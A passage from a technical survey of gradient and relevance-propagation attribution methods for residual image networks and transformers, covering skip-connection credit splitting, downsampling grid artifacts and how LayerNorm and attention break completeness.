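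De and Smith (2020) support the first part of this account in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, showing that batch normalization initially shrinks each branch relative to its skip by a factor on the order of the square root of the depth. But the path that takes every skip does not always stay important. *Step by Step Network* (2025) reports that in a 482-layer version of DeiT, an image transformer, the original signal's share of the running sum quickly approaches zero as the blocks add their results.

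Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, kept the signs of the contributions so that cancellation would be visible. For 1,024 photographs of birds, Shu calculated how a slight change in background texture shifts an inner layer, then measured how four groups of paths carry that shift to the output. The summary statistic is the square of the summed contributions divided by the sum of their squares. Values above 1 mean the contributions mostly reinforce one another, and values below 1 mean they mostly cancel. For the eight paths in the table above, the statistic is 5.8 with a slope of 0.5 and 0.008 with a slope of −0.5.

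| Network | Type | Reinforcement (above 1) or cancellation (below 1) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 1.158 |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 1.754 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 1.113 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 0.284 |

In ViT-B/16, paths that combine attention and feed-forward layers opposed the other groups. The groups cancelled about as strongly under random shifts as under texture shifts, so the cancellation is not specific to backgrounds. The value also depends on how the paths are grouped, and it rose to 0.409 when Shu grouped the same paths by depth.

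In the last two blocks of ResNet-18, the path through both branches held 90.6% of the gradient energy, a measure based on squared size. This is the reverse of short-path dominance, but the two findings are compatible because two blocks have only four paths, and the longest dominates if the branches have large derivatives. If each branch has a derivative of 3, the four paths contribute 1, 3, 3 and 9, and the longest has 81% of the total squared size. The short-path dominance found with 54 blocks therefore does not carry over to every residual network.

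### What this means for attribution

Ordinary backpropagation adds up all the paths, so completeness does not depend on which paths dominate. In the bias-free example with slopes of −0.5 and an input of 4, the output and the input-times-gradient score are both 0.5. The score is complete, but it is the sum of 4 from the path that takes every skip and −3.5 from all the others. Someone who saw only the score would not expect removing one branch to double the output.

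Many blocks can matter even when short paths dominate, because different short paths use different blocks. In the example with 54 blocks and a slope of 0.25, the paths through any one branch together carry a fifth of the gradient.

A branch can also contribute substantially to the output while carrying little gradient. Suppose a branch computes 1 − ReLU(1 − h), the saturating function from earlier sections. At h = 2 the block outputs 3, with 2 from the skip connection and 1 from the branch. The branch's gradient is zero there, so all the gradient flows through the skip connection, and input-times-gradient accounts for only 2. The missing 1 is a bias term. Rules other than the gradient can divide the credit differently where the skip connection and branch meet, as the next section explains.

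In transformers, the skips also favor some tokens over others. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) analyzes a theoretical model in which the last token's gradient can reach the output entirely through skips, while signals from earlier tokens must pass through attention at least once, which dilutes them. A large gradient on the last token may therefore come from the architecture rather than from anything the model has learned. *Context Staircase* (2026) splits the training gradient for a token's embedding (its initial vector) into direct, attention and feed-forward contributions. The direct part depends only on which tokens follow that token in the training text, so a gradient dominated by it would carry little information about the wider context. The LayerNorm at the start of each branch causes further problems, which the section on transformers covers.

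### The grid left by downsampling

Image networks lower their resolution at a few blocks, often using convolutions with a stride of 2, which compute a result at only every second position in each direction. The skip in such a block cannot pass its input on unchanged because the sizes no longer match, so ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 use a 1-by-1 convolution with stride 2 for the skip. This convolution reads only one position in each 2-by-2 square. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) point out in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* that only a quarter of the positions therefore receive gradient through the skip.

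The branch can still reach the positions that the skip misses. If the skip has a derivative of 1 and the branch adds 0.5 everywhere, the gradients in each 2-by-2 square are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the map shows a regular grid. The branch may also add its own pattern, because a 3-by-3 filter with stride 2 uses some positions once, some twice and some four times.

The grid is calculated correctly, since the skip ignores three positions in four, but it is unrelated to the content of the image. The same researchers used gradient descent to reconstruct images from the activations of an untrained ResNet-34. They found noise that training could not have caused and traced it to the strided convolutions.

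### Attempts to remove the grid

In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) tested three remedies. They computed score maps at inner layers, where the grid was strong, and left the network's first downsampling layer unchanged.

- **Bilinear surrogate:** Two ordinary convolutions, with a step between them that shrinks the image by interpolation, replace each strided convolution. The researchers trained these replacements to reproduce the original layers' outputs.
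- **Backward hook:** The forward pass stays the same. In the backward pass, the method makes four copies of the gradient from each strided convolution, shifts them by zero or one position in each direction, and averages them.
- **Forward hook:** Each strided convolution runs on four shifted copies of its input, and the network uses the average of the results. The ordinary gradient is then smooth.

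The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and the results for DeepLIFT maps. Total variation measures how much neighboring scores differ. The insertion test adds the pixels with the highest attribution scores to a blurred image, so higher results are better, unlike in the deletion test. The last three columns compare each remedy with the original network, averaged over several models and layers.

| Network | ResNet-34 accuracy | ResNet-50 accuracy | Reduction in total variation | Insertion score | Deletion score |
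|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.29% | 76.15% | – | – | – |
| Bilinear surrogate | 73.12% | 76.05% | 10.5% | 2.14% higher | 11.8% higher |
| Backward hook | 73.29% | 76.15% | 13.9% | 0.84% higher | 16.2% higher |
| Forward hook | 53.25% | 73.00% | 17.2% | 7.02% lower | 44.2% higher |

All three remedies made the maps smoother but worsened their deletion scores. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the scores worsened because the original network relies on fewer pixels, while the surrogate relies on pixels more evenly. That cannot explain the backward hook's result, because the hook leaves the network's predictions unchanged. A more likely explanation is that smoothing removes some accurate information about which positions the network uses.

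The backward hook can also break completeness. Suppose the activations in a 2-by-2 square are 8, 0, 0 and 0, and the output equals the first activation. The gradient is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere, so the scores sum to 8. Averaging the shifted copies gives every position a gradient of 0.25, so the scores sum to only 2.

Smoother maps can still be easier to use. On scans of tumor tissue, the surrogate's maps showed individual cell nuclei, which were unclear in the map at the input. Herdt and colleagues recommend trying the backward hook first, because it needs no training, and then training a surrogate if the maps look useful.

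The network can also be designed to avoid the pattern. *Checkerboard-Artifact-Free Image-Enhancement Network Considering Local and Global Features* (2020) describes fixed smoothing layers that prevent it in both the forward and backward passes. Grabska-Barwińska recommends max pooling. She found that combining maps from many layers helped in VGG-16, which uses max pooling, but that the benefit did not extend beyond the top two layers in ResNet-50. She suspects that the downsampling method is responsible. Max pooling also sends gradient to only one position in each window, but that position depends on the image, so the gaps do not form a fixed grid.

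## How should credit be split where a skip connection rejoins its block?

Conservation fixes the total credit that the skip and the branch receive, but not how they share it. The gradient credits each side with its own signed value, so it shows when one side partly or fully cancels the other. Several newer rules instead give both sides positive credit, which keeps the scores small and stable but hides the cancellation. These rules often score well in tests, but the tests usually also changed other parts of the method, so they do not show which split is best.

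### What the gradient does at an addition

Let y = s + b, where s is the value from the skip and b is the value from the branch. If the output's derivative with respect to y is g, its derivatives with respect to s and b are also g, because a small increase in either one raises y by the same amount. The input-times-gradient scores of the two sides therefore satisfy

s · g + b · g = y · g

The right-hand side is the score of y, so the addition passes down exactly the credit it receives. The skip's share goes straight to the block's input, while the branch's share first passes back through the branch's layers. The standard LRP procedure, described in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024), adds the two amounts at the block's input.

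### Five ways to divide one unit of credit

Suppose the skip is 3, the branch is −2, and one unit of credit arrives at their sum, which is 1.

| Rule | Skip | Branch | What the split implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| By signed value | 3 | −2 | The branch cancelled 2 of the skip's 3. |
| Fixed shares for each sign (2 and −1) | 2 | −1 | The branch opposed the skip, but by how much does not matter. |
| Positive values only | 1 | 0 | The branch played no part. |
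| By magnitude | 0.6 | 0.4 | Both sides supported the sum, in proportion to their size. |
| Equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | Both sides supported the sum to the same extent. |

Every row sums to 1, so a conservation check cannot distinguish the rules. Only the signed split matches the effect of deleting the skip or the branch. Deleting the branch raises the sum by 2, and deleting the skip lowers it by 3. Splitting by signed value and splitting by magnitude give different answers only when the two values have opposite signs and so offset each other.

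Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, prove a general version of this point. They show that passing credit back to each unit's inputs in proportion to any chosen reference numbers conserves credit, provided those numbers do not sum to zero. This is also the only conserving division that keeps those proportions. Using the signed values, their magnitudes or a constant as the reference gives three of the rules in the table. Gibaru and Nyiri note that the theorem does not identify a correct reference or guarantee that the scores describe the model faithfully.

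The equal split needs no information about the two values. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025) uses it, dividing the credit at each residual addition equally among the inputs. It calls this LRP-0, but LRP-0, the basic LRP rule, gives equal shares only when the two values are equal. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) recasts attribution as a game played from the output toward the input and treats a skip connection as a random move to one of the two summands, so the credits depend on the probabilities of the two moves.

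Cancellation is common enough in trained models for the choice to matter. As described in the previous section, Shu found it between groups of paths in an image transformer. *MambaLIFT* (2026) presents a method that keeps signed credit separate for each route through a block of VMamba, an image model that scans a picture in several directions. In the scanning branch of the first block, an internal bypass had positive credit and the other routes had mainly negative credit, so they partly cancelled in the branch's total. Splitting by magnitude would have made all of these credits positive.

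### LRP's basic rule

If unit j has credit Rⱼ, LRP's basic rule gives each of its inputs a share in proportion to its contribution zᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢxᵢ, and each input adds up the shares it receives:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

The sum over k can include the unit's bias, which then absorbs part of the credit. A residual addition is a unit with two weights of 1 and no bias, so the basic rule splits its credit between the two inputs in proportion to their signed values.

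Splitting credit in proportion to each contribution becomes unstable when the contributions nearly cancel. If the skip connection contributes 3.00 and the branch contributes −2.99, their sum is 0.01, so one unit of credit becomes 300 for the skip and −299 for the branch. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) gives a similar example with values eᵃ and 1 − eᵃ. As a increases, the two shares grow without limit in opposite directions, while their total stays at 1.

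This explosion happens only when a large credit arrives at a small sum. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that in a network of ReLU and max-pooling units, the basic rule with biases included is the same as input-times-gradient. The credit arriving at the sum is then 0.01 · g, so dividing by 0.01 cancels that factor and leaves shares of 3.00 · g and −2.99 · g, which are no larger than usual. Shares in the hundreds appear when a different rule higher up, or a different kind of layer, assigns credit that does not shrink with the sum.

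A milder instability remains in ReLU networks, because input-times-gradient scores jump when a unit switches on or off, as described in the earlier section on biases. Gibaru and Nyiri measured the effect of such jumps in VGG-16 by adding noise to 40 photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.00001. The basic LRP rule's maps changed by a median of 1.5%, compared with 0.06% to 0.11% for three other LRP rules.

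### The usual repairs, applied to a skip connection

The epsilon rule adds a small number ε to the denominator. With ε = 0.25, the shares in the example become 3/1.25 = 2.4 and −2/1.25 = −1.6, which sum to 0.8. The rule reduces the instability by discarding some of the credit, so conservation is no longer exact.

The gamma rule increases the influence of positive weights. In the form given in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Nyiri and Gibaru, 2025), it has no effect at a residual addition. Both weights there are 1, so the rule multiplies both contributions by the same factor, which cancels.

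The alpha-beta rule divides one fixed share of the credit among the positive contributions and another among the negative ones. Shares of 2 and −1 give the second row of the table, and shares of 1 and 0 give the third, known as the z⁺ rule. Both versions can fail to conserve credit at an addition. If the skip is 3 and the branch is 2, there is no negative contribution to receive the −1 share, so the usual implementation of the first version passes down twice the credit it received. If both values are negative, there is no positive contribution to receive credit, so the z⁺ rule loses all of it.

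In ReLU networks, later layers usually receive non-negative values, but other activation functions let both sides of an addition be negative. Gibaru and Nyiri ran the z⁺ rule on ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image network with residual connections, using 200 photographs. The rule lost a median of 45% of the output at additions where both contributions were negative. Their fix gives all the credit to contributions of whichever sign is present.

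They also compared the rules by blurring 16-by-16 patches of each image, once from the highest score to the lowest and once in the reverse order. They measured the area between the two resulting curves, where a larger area is better.

| Rule in ConvNeXt-Tiny | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Input-times-gradient | 0.063 |
| LRP's basic rule | 0.216 |
| z⁺ rule with the repair | 0.216 |
| Shares set by each unit's activity | 0.249 |

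The basic rule differs from input-times-gradient here because ConvNeXt uses GELU and LayerNorm, and because Gibaru and Nyiri treated the LayerNorm divisor as a constant, a technique covered in a later section. The basic rule tied with the z⁺ rule, even though the z⁺ rule removes negative credit and the basic rule keeps it. Shares of 2 and −1 also keep negative credit, and with them the absolute values of the scores summed to 21 times the output in the median image. These experiments changed the rule in every layer, so they compare whole methods and don't show which split works best at the additions.

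Chefer and colleagues correct the signed split at the addition by rescaling the skip's credits and the branch's credits so that the two totals are positive and proportional to their original sizes. For a single unit with values of 3 and −2, this gives 0.6 and 0.4, the same as splitting by magnitude.

With more units the results differ, because the rescaling uses only the totals. Suppose two units have skips of 3 and 2, branches of −2 and −1, and a credit of 1 each. The signed credits total 5 for the skip and −3 for the branch, and the rescaled totals are 1.25 and 0.75. The skip's credits become 0.75 and 0.5, and the branch's become 0.5 and 0.25. The overall total is still 2, but the first unit's credits sum to 1.25 and the second's to 0.75, so credit has moved between units that have no connection at this point. The method also bounds only the totals, so if one side's credits are 300 and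 −299, which sum to 1, the rescaling can leave both in the hundreds.

### Relevance Splitting for ResNet

Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, split by magnitude at every unit separately. If credit R arrives at a unit, the skip receives

R · |s| / (|s| + |b|)

and the branch receives the rest. Neither share can exceed R, so near-cancellation causes no explosion. They call this ratio-based splitting and compare it with an equal split. The other layers use the z⁺ rule, and ReLU and batch normalization pass credit through unchanged.

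In most blocks of a ResNet-50, the skip carries the output of an earlier ReLU, so it is never negative. Another ReLU follows the addition, so credit arrives only where the sum is positive. Splitting by signed value and splitting by magnitude therefore differ in these blocks only where the branch is negative but smaller in magnitude than the skip. In that case the branch suppresses a feature without eliminating it. If the skip is 3 and the branch is −2, splitting by magnitude gives the branch 40% of the credit, which the z⁺ rule passes to the inputs that raised the branch's value. The inputs that made the branch negative get nothing, so the final map cannot show evidence against the predicted class.

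Otsuki and colleagues tested Relevance Splitting on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet and 1,000 from a collection covering 200 bird species. Their main measure was the insertion score minus the deletion score. The method scored 0.545 on ImageNet and 0.582 on the birds. The best alternatives were Grad-CAM on ImageNet, with 0.371, and Score-CAM on the birds, with 0.457. Ordinary LRP scored 0.011 on both.

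An ablation on ImageNet varied how credit was split and whether skips that leave their input unchanged received any. The skips in downsampling blocks transform their input, and they received credit in every version.

| Credit to unchanged skips | Split | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Equal | 0.543 | 0.033 | 0.510 |
| No | By magnitude | 0.543 | 0.033 | 0.510 |
| Yes | Equal | 0.553 | 0.036 | 0.517 |
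| Yes | By magnitude | 0.563 | 0.018 | 0.545 |

Splitting by magnitude beat the equal split by 0.028 when all skips received credit. The ablation did not include the signed split, so it does not show whether recording cancellation would help or hurt.

Two other choices had larger effects. The first is Heat Quantization, a final step that rounds the attribution scores to a few levels because the raw maps concentrated too much credit in irrelevant places. In the version that gives unchanged skips no credit, this step raised the evaluation score from 0.376 to 0.510. Without it, that version scored almost the same as Grad-CAM. Rounding also creates many ties, so part of the gain may come from how the software orders tied pixels. The second is the rule for the ordinary layers. Using the epsilon rule in the layers nearest the output raised the full method's evaluation score from 0.545 to 0.644.

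Otsuki and colleagues confirmed on 100 images that the total credit at each of three points in the network, including the input, equals the predicted probability. The design guarantees this because every step passes on all the credit it receives. The biases get no share, so the features also receive credit for the biases' contribution. Heat Quantization then changes the pixel scores, so the maps used for the reported results no longer sum to the output.

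The magnitude split also produced unwanted grid patterns in the maps. Otsuki and colleagues don't explain them, but the strided convolutions described in the previous section are a plausible cause. About 31% of the maps scored no better than Grad-CAM's average. Among the 100 worst, the most common fault was highlighting too small an area.

### Relative LRP

Nyiri and Gibaru try to avoid small denominators by not dividing by the sum at all. In Relative LRP, a unit with M inputs and credit Rⱼ gives input i the amount

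wⱼᵢxᵢ · Rⱼ / M

The paper describes the method as conserving credit up to a multiplicative factor, but the factor depends on the input. The results below are for the earlier bias-free network 2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂), with every layer treated as fully connected.

| Input | Output | Input-times-gradient | Relative LRP | Total of Relative LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 5 | 6 and −1 | 15 and −3.75 | 11.25 |
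| (6, 2) | 10 | 12 and −2 | 120 and −30 | 90 |

The total is 2.25 times the output at the first input and 9 times the output at the second. The attributions also have a ratio of 4 to 1 in size, instead of the 6 to 1 that input-times-gradient gives, because the method never divides out a hidden unit's value and so gives strongly active units extra influence.

At a residual block, Nyiri and Gibaru found that adding the contributions from the two sides produced artifacts, because one side could be much larger than the other. They therefore rescale each side before adding, so that its total at the block's input equals its total at the block's output. They describe an unchanged skip as having the same contributions at both ends. If the branch also starts from the block's full credit, each side ends up with the same total, and the rule amounts to an equal split multiplied by 2. The split would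 then be the same for values of 3 and −2 as for values of 3 and 300.

The rescaling also brings back division by small values, which the method was meant to avoid. If a side's contributions at the block's input are 5 and −4.9, they sum to 0.1, and rescaling them to a total of 1 gives 50 and −49. Nyiri and Gibaru acknowledge that skip connections are the one place where their method may have this problem.

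In a test on handwritten digits, the classifier still recognized more than 98% of the images when given only the 5% of pixels with the largest absolute scores. That classifier has no skip connections, so the result supports the general rule but not the treatment of residual blocks.

### GradSkip

The rules so far look only at the sizes of the two sides. GradSkip, introduced by Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, also uses gradients to decide how much credit takes each route. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. GradSkip scores whole patches in these steps:

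1. It runs the model forward and backward once, recording each block's output, the gradient at that output, and the attention weights.
2. It rescales the gradients so that every block's gradient has the same overall size, equal to the average across blocks.
3. In the last block, it multiplies the absolute gradients by the absolute outputs and adds them up for each patch. It then divides by the total, so that the patches' credits sum to 1.
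4. It weights the attention heads, which are separate attention calculations within a block. Half of a head's weight reflects the size of the gradients at the patches it attends to, and half reflects how narrowly it focuses. A head whose gradient measure is below 25% of the largest gets zero for that half.
5. It combines the heads into one table of attention weights and multiplies each weight by the size of the attended patch's vector. Each row of the table is then scaled to sum to 1.
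6. It calculates a gate between 0 and 1 from the gradients and the values entering and leaving the block. This fraction of the credit, called the main share, moves between patches according to the table. The remainder, the skip share, stays on its current patch.
7. It repeats steps 4 to 6 for each earlier block, restoring the total credit after each one.

The last part of step 7 changes almost nothing. Each row of the table sums to 1, and the two shares together sum to 1, so the total is already correct apart from rounding. All the credits are positive, so GradSkip cannot show that a patch counted against the class.

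Buratti and colleagues tested GradSkip on two vision transformers, ViT-Base and DeiT-Base, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs and BloodMNIST, a set of blood cell images. The table shows the ImageNet results for insertion minus deletion, and the ranges cover three ways of replacing pixels. The pointing test measures how often the highest-scoring point falls on the object. MUTEX builds masks from the attention weights, TIS measures the effect of removing tokens, and AttnLRP is a version of LRP for transformers.

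| Method | Insertion minus deletion, ViT-Base | Insertion minus deletion, DeiT-Base | Pointing test, ViT-Base | Billions of operations per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSkip | 0.44–0.45 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.868 | 69 |
| MUTEX | 0.40–0.43 | 0.44 | 0.861 | 1,003 |
| TIS | 0.38–0.42 | 0.41–0.42 | 0.823 | 17,809 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.768 | 378 |
| AttnLRP | 0.26–0.30 | 0.29–0.32 | 0.484 | 67 |

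GradSkip was slightly better than MUTEX and used about one-fourteenth of the computation. Its lead was between 0 and 0.03 on BloodMNIST and was largest on ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have outlined every object. On ADE20K, the overlap between the highlighted area and the outlined object was 0.371 for GradSkip and 0.241 for MUTEX, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The ablations cover only how attention heads are weighted. Removing the 25% threshold lowered the ViT-Base score from 0.45 to 0.37. Using only the focus measure lowered it to 0.33, and using only the gradient measure lowered it to 0.35. Buratti and colleagues did not test GradSkip without the gate or the rescaling, so the good results support the head weighting but are not evidence for the treatment of skip connections.

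### Does GradSkip's main share measure the branch?

Buratti and colleagues state that a block that mostly passes its input through will contribute little to the explanation, because most of the credit will follow the skip. The formula for the gate does not have this effect. It compares the absolute value of gradient times block output, called the main term, with the absolute value of gradient times block input:

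main share = Σ|g · output| / (Σ|g · output| + Σ|g · input|)

The block's output already includes the skip, so the formula counts the skip on both sides of the comparison. For a single number, the gradient cancels. A skip value of 3 gives the following results.

| Branch | Block output | GradSkip's main share | Branch's share by magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
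| −2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −6 | −3 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

A block that does nothing sends half its credit through attention. A branch that cancels the skip completely gets no credit, and one that reverses the skip's sign gets the same share as one that does nothing. Replacing the output in the formula with the output minus the input would isolate what the block added and give the values in the last column.

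Even with that correction, GradSkip would misplace credit for the feed-forward network in a transformer block. This network processes each token separately, so its credit should stay on the same patch, but GradSkip sends the entire main share through the attention table.

### Does the rescaling make the gradients complete?

Rescaling the gradients has no effect on GradSkip's maps, although Buratti and colleagues write that it "promotes" FullGrad-completeness, the property that the input and explicit bias terms sum to the output. The rescaling multiplies all the gradients in a block by one positive number, and every later step uses those gradients only in ratios. The number cancels when step 3 divides by the total, when step 4 compares each head with the largest and normalizes the weights, and when step 6 calculates the gate. The published formula for step 5 also multiplies each row of the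 table by the size of a gradient, but scaling the row to sum to 1 removes that factor.

In a method where rescaling did affect the scores, it would not guarantee completeness, because the scaling factor depends on the sizes of the gradients, not on the output or the biases. Rescaling could even break completeness where it already held. In the bias-free example above, halving the gradient at (3, 1) would give input-times-gradient scores of 3 and −0.5, which sum to 2.5 instead of the output, 5.

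*LibraGrad* (2024) introduced the term FullGrad-completeness and restores this property by removing or scaling particular backward paths inside the operations that break it. LayerNorm is one such operation, and *XAI for Transformers* (2022) proves that input-times-gradient never conserves credit through it. Buratti and colleagues report no completeness errors for GradSkip. GradSkip's scores sum to 1 whatever the output is, so their total is the same for a logit of 2 as for a logit of 20.

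## Why do gradient scores stop adding up in transformers?

Transformers multiply and divide values that depend on the input, and the chain rule does not conserve credit through these operations. A product passes down twice the credit it receives, and a quotient passes down none. LayerNorm passes down almost none because it divides its input by that input's standard deviation. Attention and smooth activation functions add further errors that vary with the input. All of these operations break completeness even in a network without biases.

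### One calculation for every operation

As in the proof for positively homogeneous functions, the input-times-gradient scores sum to the rate at which the output changes when every input feature grows by the same proportion. They therefore add up to the output only if increasing every feature by 1% raises the output by 1%. Few of the operations that are new in transformers meet this condition.

| Operation | Input | Output | Scores | Total |
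|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, x₁x₂ | (2, 3) | 6 | 6 and 6 | 12 |
| Quotient, x₁/x₂ | (6, 2) | 3 | 3 and −3 | 0 |
| SiLU, x · sigmoid(x) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Gate, SiLU(x₁) · x₂ | (1, 1) | 0.73 | 0.93 and 0.73 | 1.66 |
| LayerNorm with ε = 0.01, second entry | (1, 3) | 0.995 | −0.005 and 0.015 | 0.010 |
| Attention, example below | (2, 1) | 1.73 | 1.86 and 0.27 | 2.12 |

The quotient violates path balance just as the product does. The numerator's path receives the full 3 and the denominator's path receives −3.

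*LibraGrad* proves that completeness fails in the same way inside a larger network. If two functions each satisfy the full-gradient identity, the input and bias terms of their product sum to twice the output, and those of their quotient sum to zero. Giving the biases their own scores therefore does not restore completeness.

### Gates and smooth activations

SiLU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, multiplies its input by the input's sigmoid, so both factors depend on the input. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) show that the credit passed down exceeds the credit received by an amount proportional to x²σ′(x), where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid. At x = 1, this excess is 0.20, or 27% of the output.

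The excess is never more than about 0.44, so it matters little for large positive inputs, where SiLU is almost the same as x. For negative inputs, it can reverse the sign of the score. At x = −2, the output is −0.24 but the score is 0.18.

SwiGLU, the gate in many language models, applies SiLU to one of two values and then multiplies the two. The multiplication doubles the credit and SiLU adds its own excess, so the gate in the table passes down credit equal to 2.27 times its output. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found the same doubling in Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer that also ends its blocks with a multiplicative gate. The doubling is exact only if both multiplied values pass their own credit down correctly.

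Successive products compound the error. Squaring x three times gives x⁸, whose score is 8 times the output. But in most current transformers, a normalization layer at the start of each branch removes almost all of the branch's total credit, including any excess from a gate. The gate can still change how credit is divided among the features.

### Attention

An attention output is a weighted average of token vectors, y = Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ. The weights pᵢ come from a softmax over matching scores qᵢ. Each matching score is the product of a query, computed from the attending token, and a key, computed from token i.

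If every token vector is multiplied by k, the average changes in two ways. The vectors in it grow in proportion to k, which on its own would pass credit down exactly. But the matching scores grow as k², so the weights shift toward tokens with high matching scores. At k = 1, the weight pᵢ changes at the rate 2pᵢ(qᵢ − q̄), where q̄ is the weighted average matching score. Multiplying by xᵢ and summing over the tokens gives

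extra change in y = 2 · Cov(q, x)

Here Cov(q, x) is the covariance between the matching scores and the token vectors, with each token counted according to its attention weight. *XAI for Transformers* derives this result for gradient-based credit:

total credit below = total credit above + 2 Σⱼ Covⱼ(q, x) · ∂f/∂yⱼ

The sum runs over the attending tokens j. The paper assumes that the matching scores and token vectors both average zero, but the two terms in its derivation equal the covariance even without that assumption.

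In the table's example, the two tokens are the numbers 2 and 1. The second token attends to both, and each token's matching score is its value times the second token's value, so the matching scores are also 2 and 1. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.73 and 0.27, which give an output of 1.73. The covariance is 0.197, so the input scores total 1.73 + 2 × 0.197 = 2.12, which is 23% more than the output.

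The error disappears if all the matching scores are equal or if one token gets all the weight, because the covariance is then zero. If the tokens with the highest matching scores lower the output, the error is negative, and attention passes down less credit than it receives.

### The LayerNorm collapse

LayerNorm first subtracts the mean, which conserves credit because doubling the vector doubles every difference from the mean. It then divides each difference dᵢ by √(V + ε), where V is the variance of the entries and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

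Multiplying the input by k changes the result for entry i to

k · dᵢ / √(k²V + ε)

The derivative with respect to k at k = 1 is

dᵢ / √(V + ε) · (1 − V/(V + ε)) = zᵢ · ε/(V + ε)

where zᵢ is LayerNorm's result for that entry. The fraction is the same for every entry, so it also applies to the total credit:

total credit below = ε/(V + ε) · total credit above

For the input (1, 3), the mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so with ε = 0.01 the result is (−0.995, 0.995). The fraction of the credit that remains is 0.01/1.01, or about 1%. Doubling the input to (2, 6) changes the second entry only from 0.995 to 0.999.

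In practice the loss is greater. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives 0.000001 as an example of ε, which leaves one millionth of the credit when the variance is 1. RMSNorm has the same effect, with the mean of the squared entries in place of the variance. The learned scale does not change the fraction. The learned shift is a bias, so its share of the credit does not reach the normalization.

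Scores can sum to zero even when individual features have large scores. RMSNorm with ε = 0 turns the vector (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13). For the first output entry, the input scores are 0.54 and −0.54. The second feature's score is negative because raising that feature increases the divisor, which lowers the first entry. These scores still rank the features, but adding them to get one score for the whole token, as is common with text, gives zero.

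### The lost branch share

When LayerNorm is inside the branch, as in most current transformers, a block computes y = z + b, where z is the token's vector and b = F(LN(z)) is the result of the branch. If g is the gradient of the output with respect to y, the total credit above the block is

g · y = g · z + g · b

where the dots mean multiplying entry by entry and adding up. As at any addition, the skip receives g · z and the branch g · b.

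The total below the block is the rate at which the output changes when z is multiplied by k. The skip then carries kz, which changes the output at the rate g · z. With ε near zero, LN(kz) equals LN(z), so the branch's result stays the same and contributes nothing. Therefore

total credit below = g · z = total credit above − g · b

The branch's share of the score disappears at the normalization, so only the skip connection's share reaches the token's vector. If the skip's share is 2 and the branch's is 3, the block receives 5 and passes down 2. If the shares are 3 and −2, the block receives 1 and passes down 3, so the total can also grow.

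Suppose a token's vector is (3, 4) and a branch with RMSNorm adds twice the first normalized entry to the first feature. The output is the first feature of the result, 3 + 1.70 = 4.70. The skip connection gives the two features scores of 3 and 0, and the branch gives them 1.09 and −1.09. The final scores of 4.09 and −1.09 sum to 3, which is the skip connection's contribution to the output.

The derivation also holds when the branch contains attention. Multiplying one token's vector by k leaves its normalized vector unchanged, so the information that attention passes from it to other tokens in that block also stays the same. The token's features may each get large scores for their effect on other tokens through that attention, but those scores sum to zero.

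*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes a model in which the lost share is probably large. To recognize shapes at any size, a transformer must produce output that doesn't depend on the input's scale, but skip connections carry that scale past LayerNorm. The trained model compensated by making the attention results longer than the vectors on the skip connections, which reduces the skip connections' influence on the output.

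Many transformers also normalize the final state before computing the logits. When ε is near zero, this makes each token's total zero at the top of the stack. Each block then subtracts its branch's share on the way down, so the total that reaches a token's initial vector is the negative of the sum of its branches' shares.

For example, suppose a token enters as (3, 4) and one branch adds (1, 0). A final RMSNorm turns the sum, (4, 4), into (1, 1), and the logit is the first entry, 1. The gradient before the final normalization is (0.125, −0.125), so the branch's share is 0.125. The token's scores are 0.375 and −0.5, which sum to −0.125, and this cancels the branch's share. The token's total is negative because the branch raised the logit.

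Older models such as BERT apply LayerNorm to the sum of the skip and the branch, as the BERT equations in *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) show. The total credit reaching that sum is then close to zero, so the skip's share and the branch's share nearly cancel. If the branch conserved credit, the total below the block would also be close to zero. Any total that remains comes from errors in the branch, such as those caused by its biases and the covariance term in attention.

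### Is the missing credit an error?

Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, argue that a token that only rescales the final state should get no credit, because the normalization removes the change in scale, so the logit stays the same. The gradient before the final normalization is perpendicular to the state, so a contribution that points along the state scores zero.

They tested this on VideoMamba, a version of Mamba that classifies video clips, by comparing three ways to turn a token's contribution to the final state into a score. The first uses the classifier's weights and ignores the normalization, which makes the scores sum to the logit. The second uses the gradient at the final state, which recovers only 24% to 35% of that sum. The third averages the gradient over each block's change to the state.

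The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score for ranking patches within each frame of two video collections.

| Scoring | Something-Something v2 | Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights | 0.348 | 0.396 |
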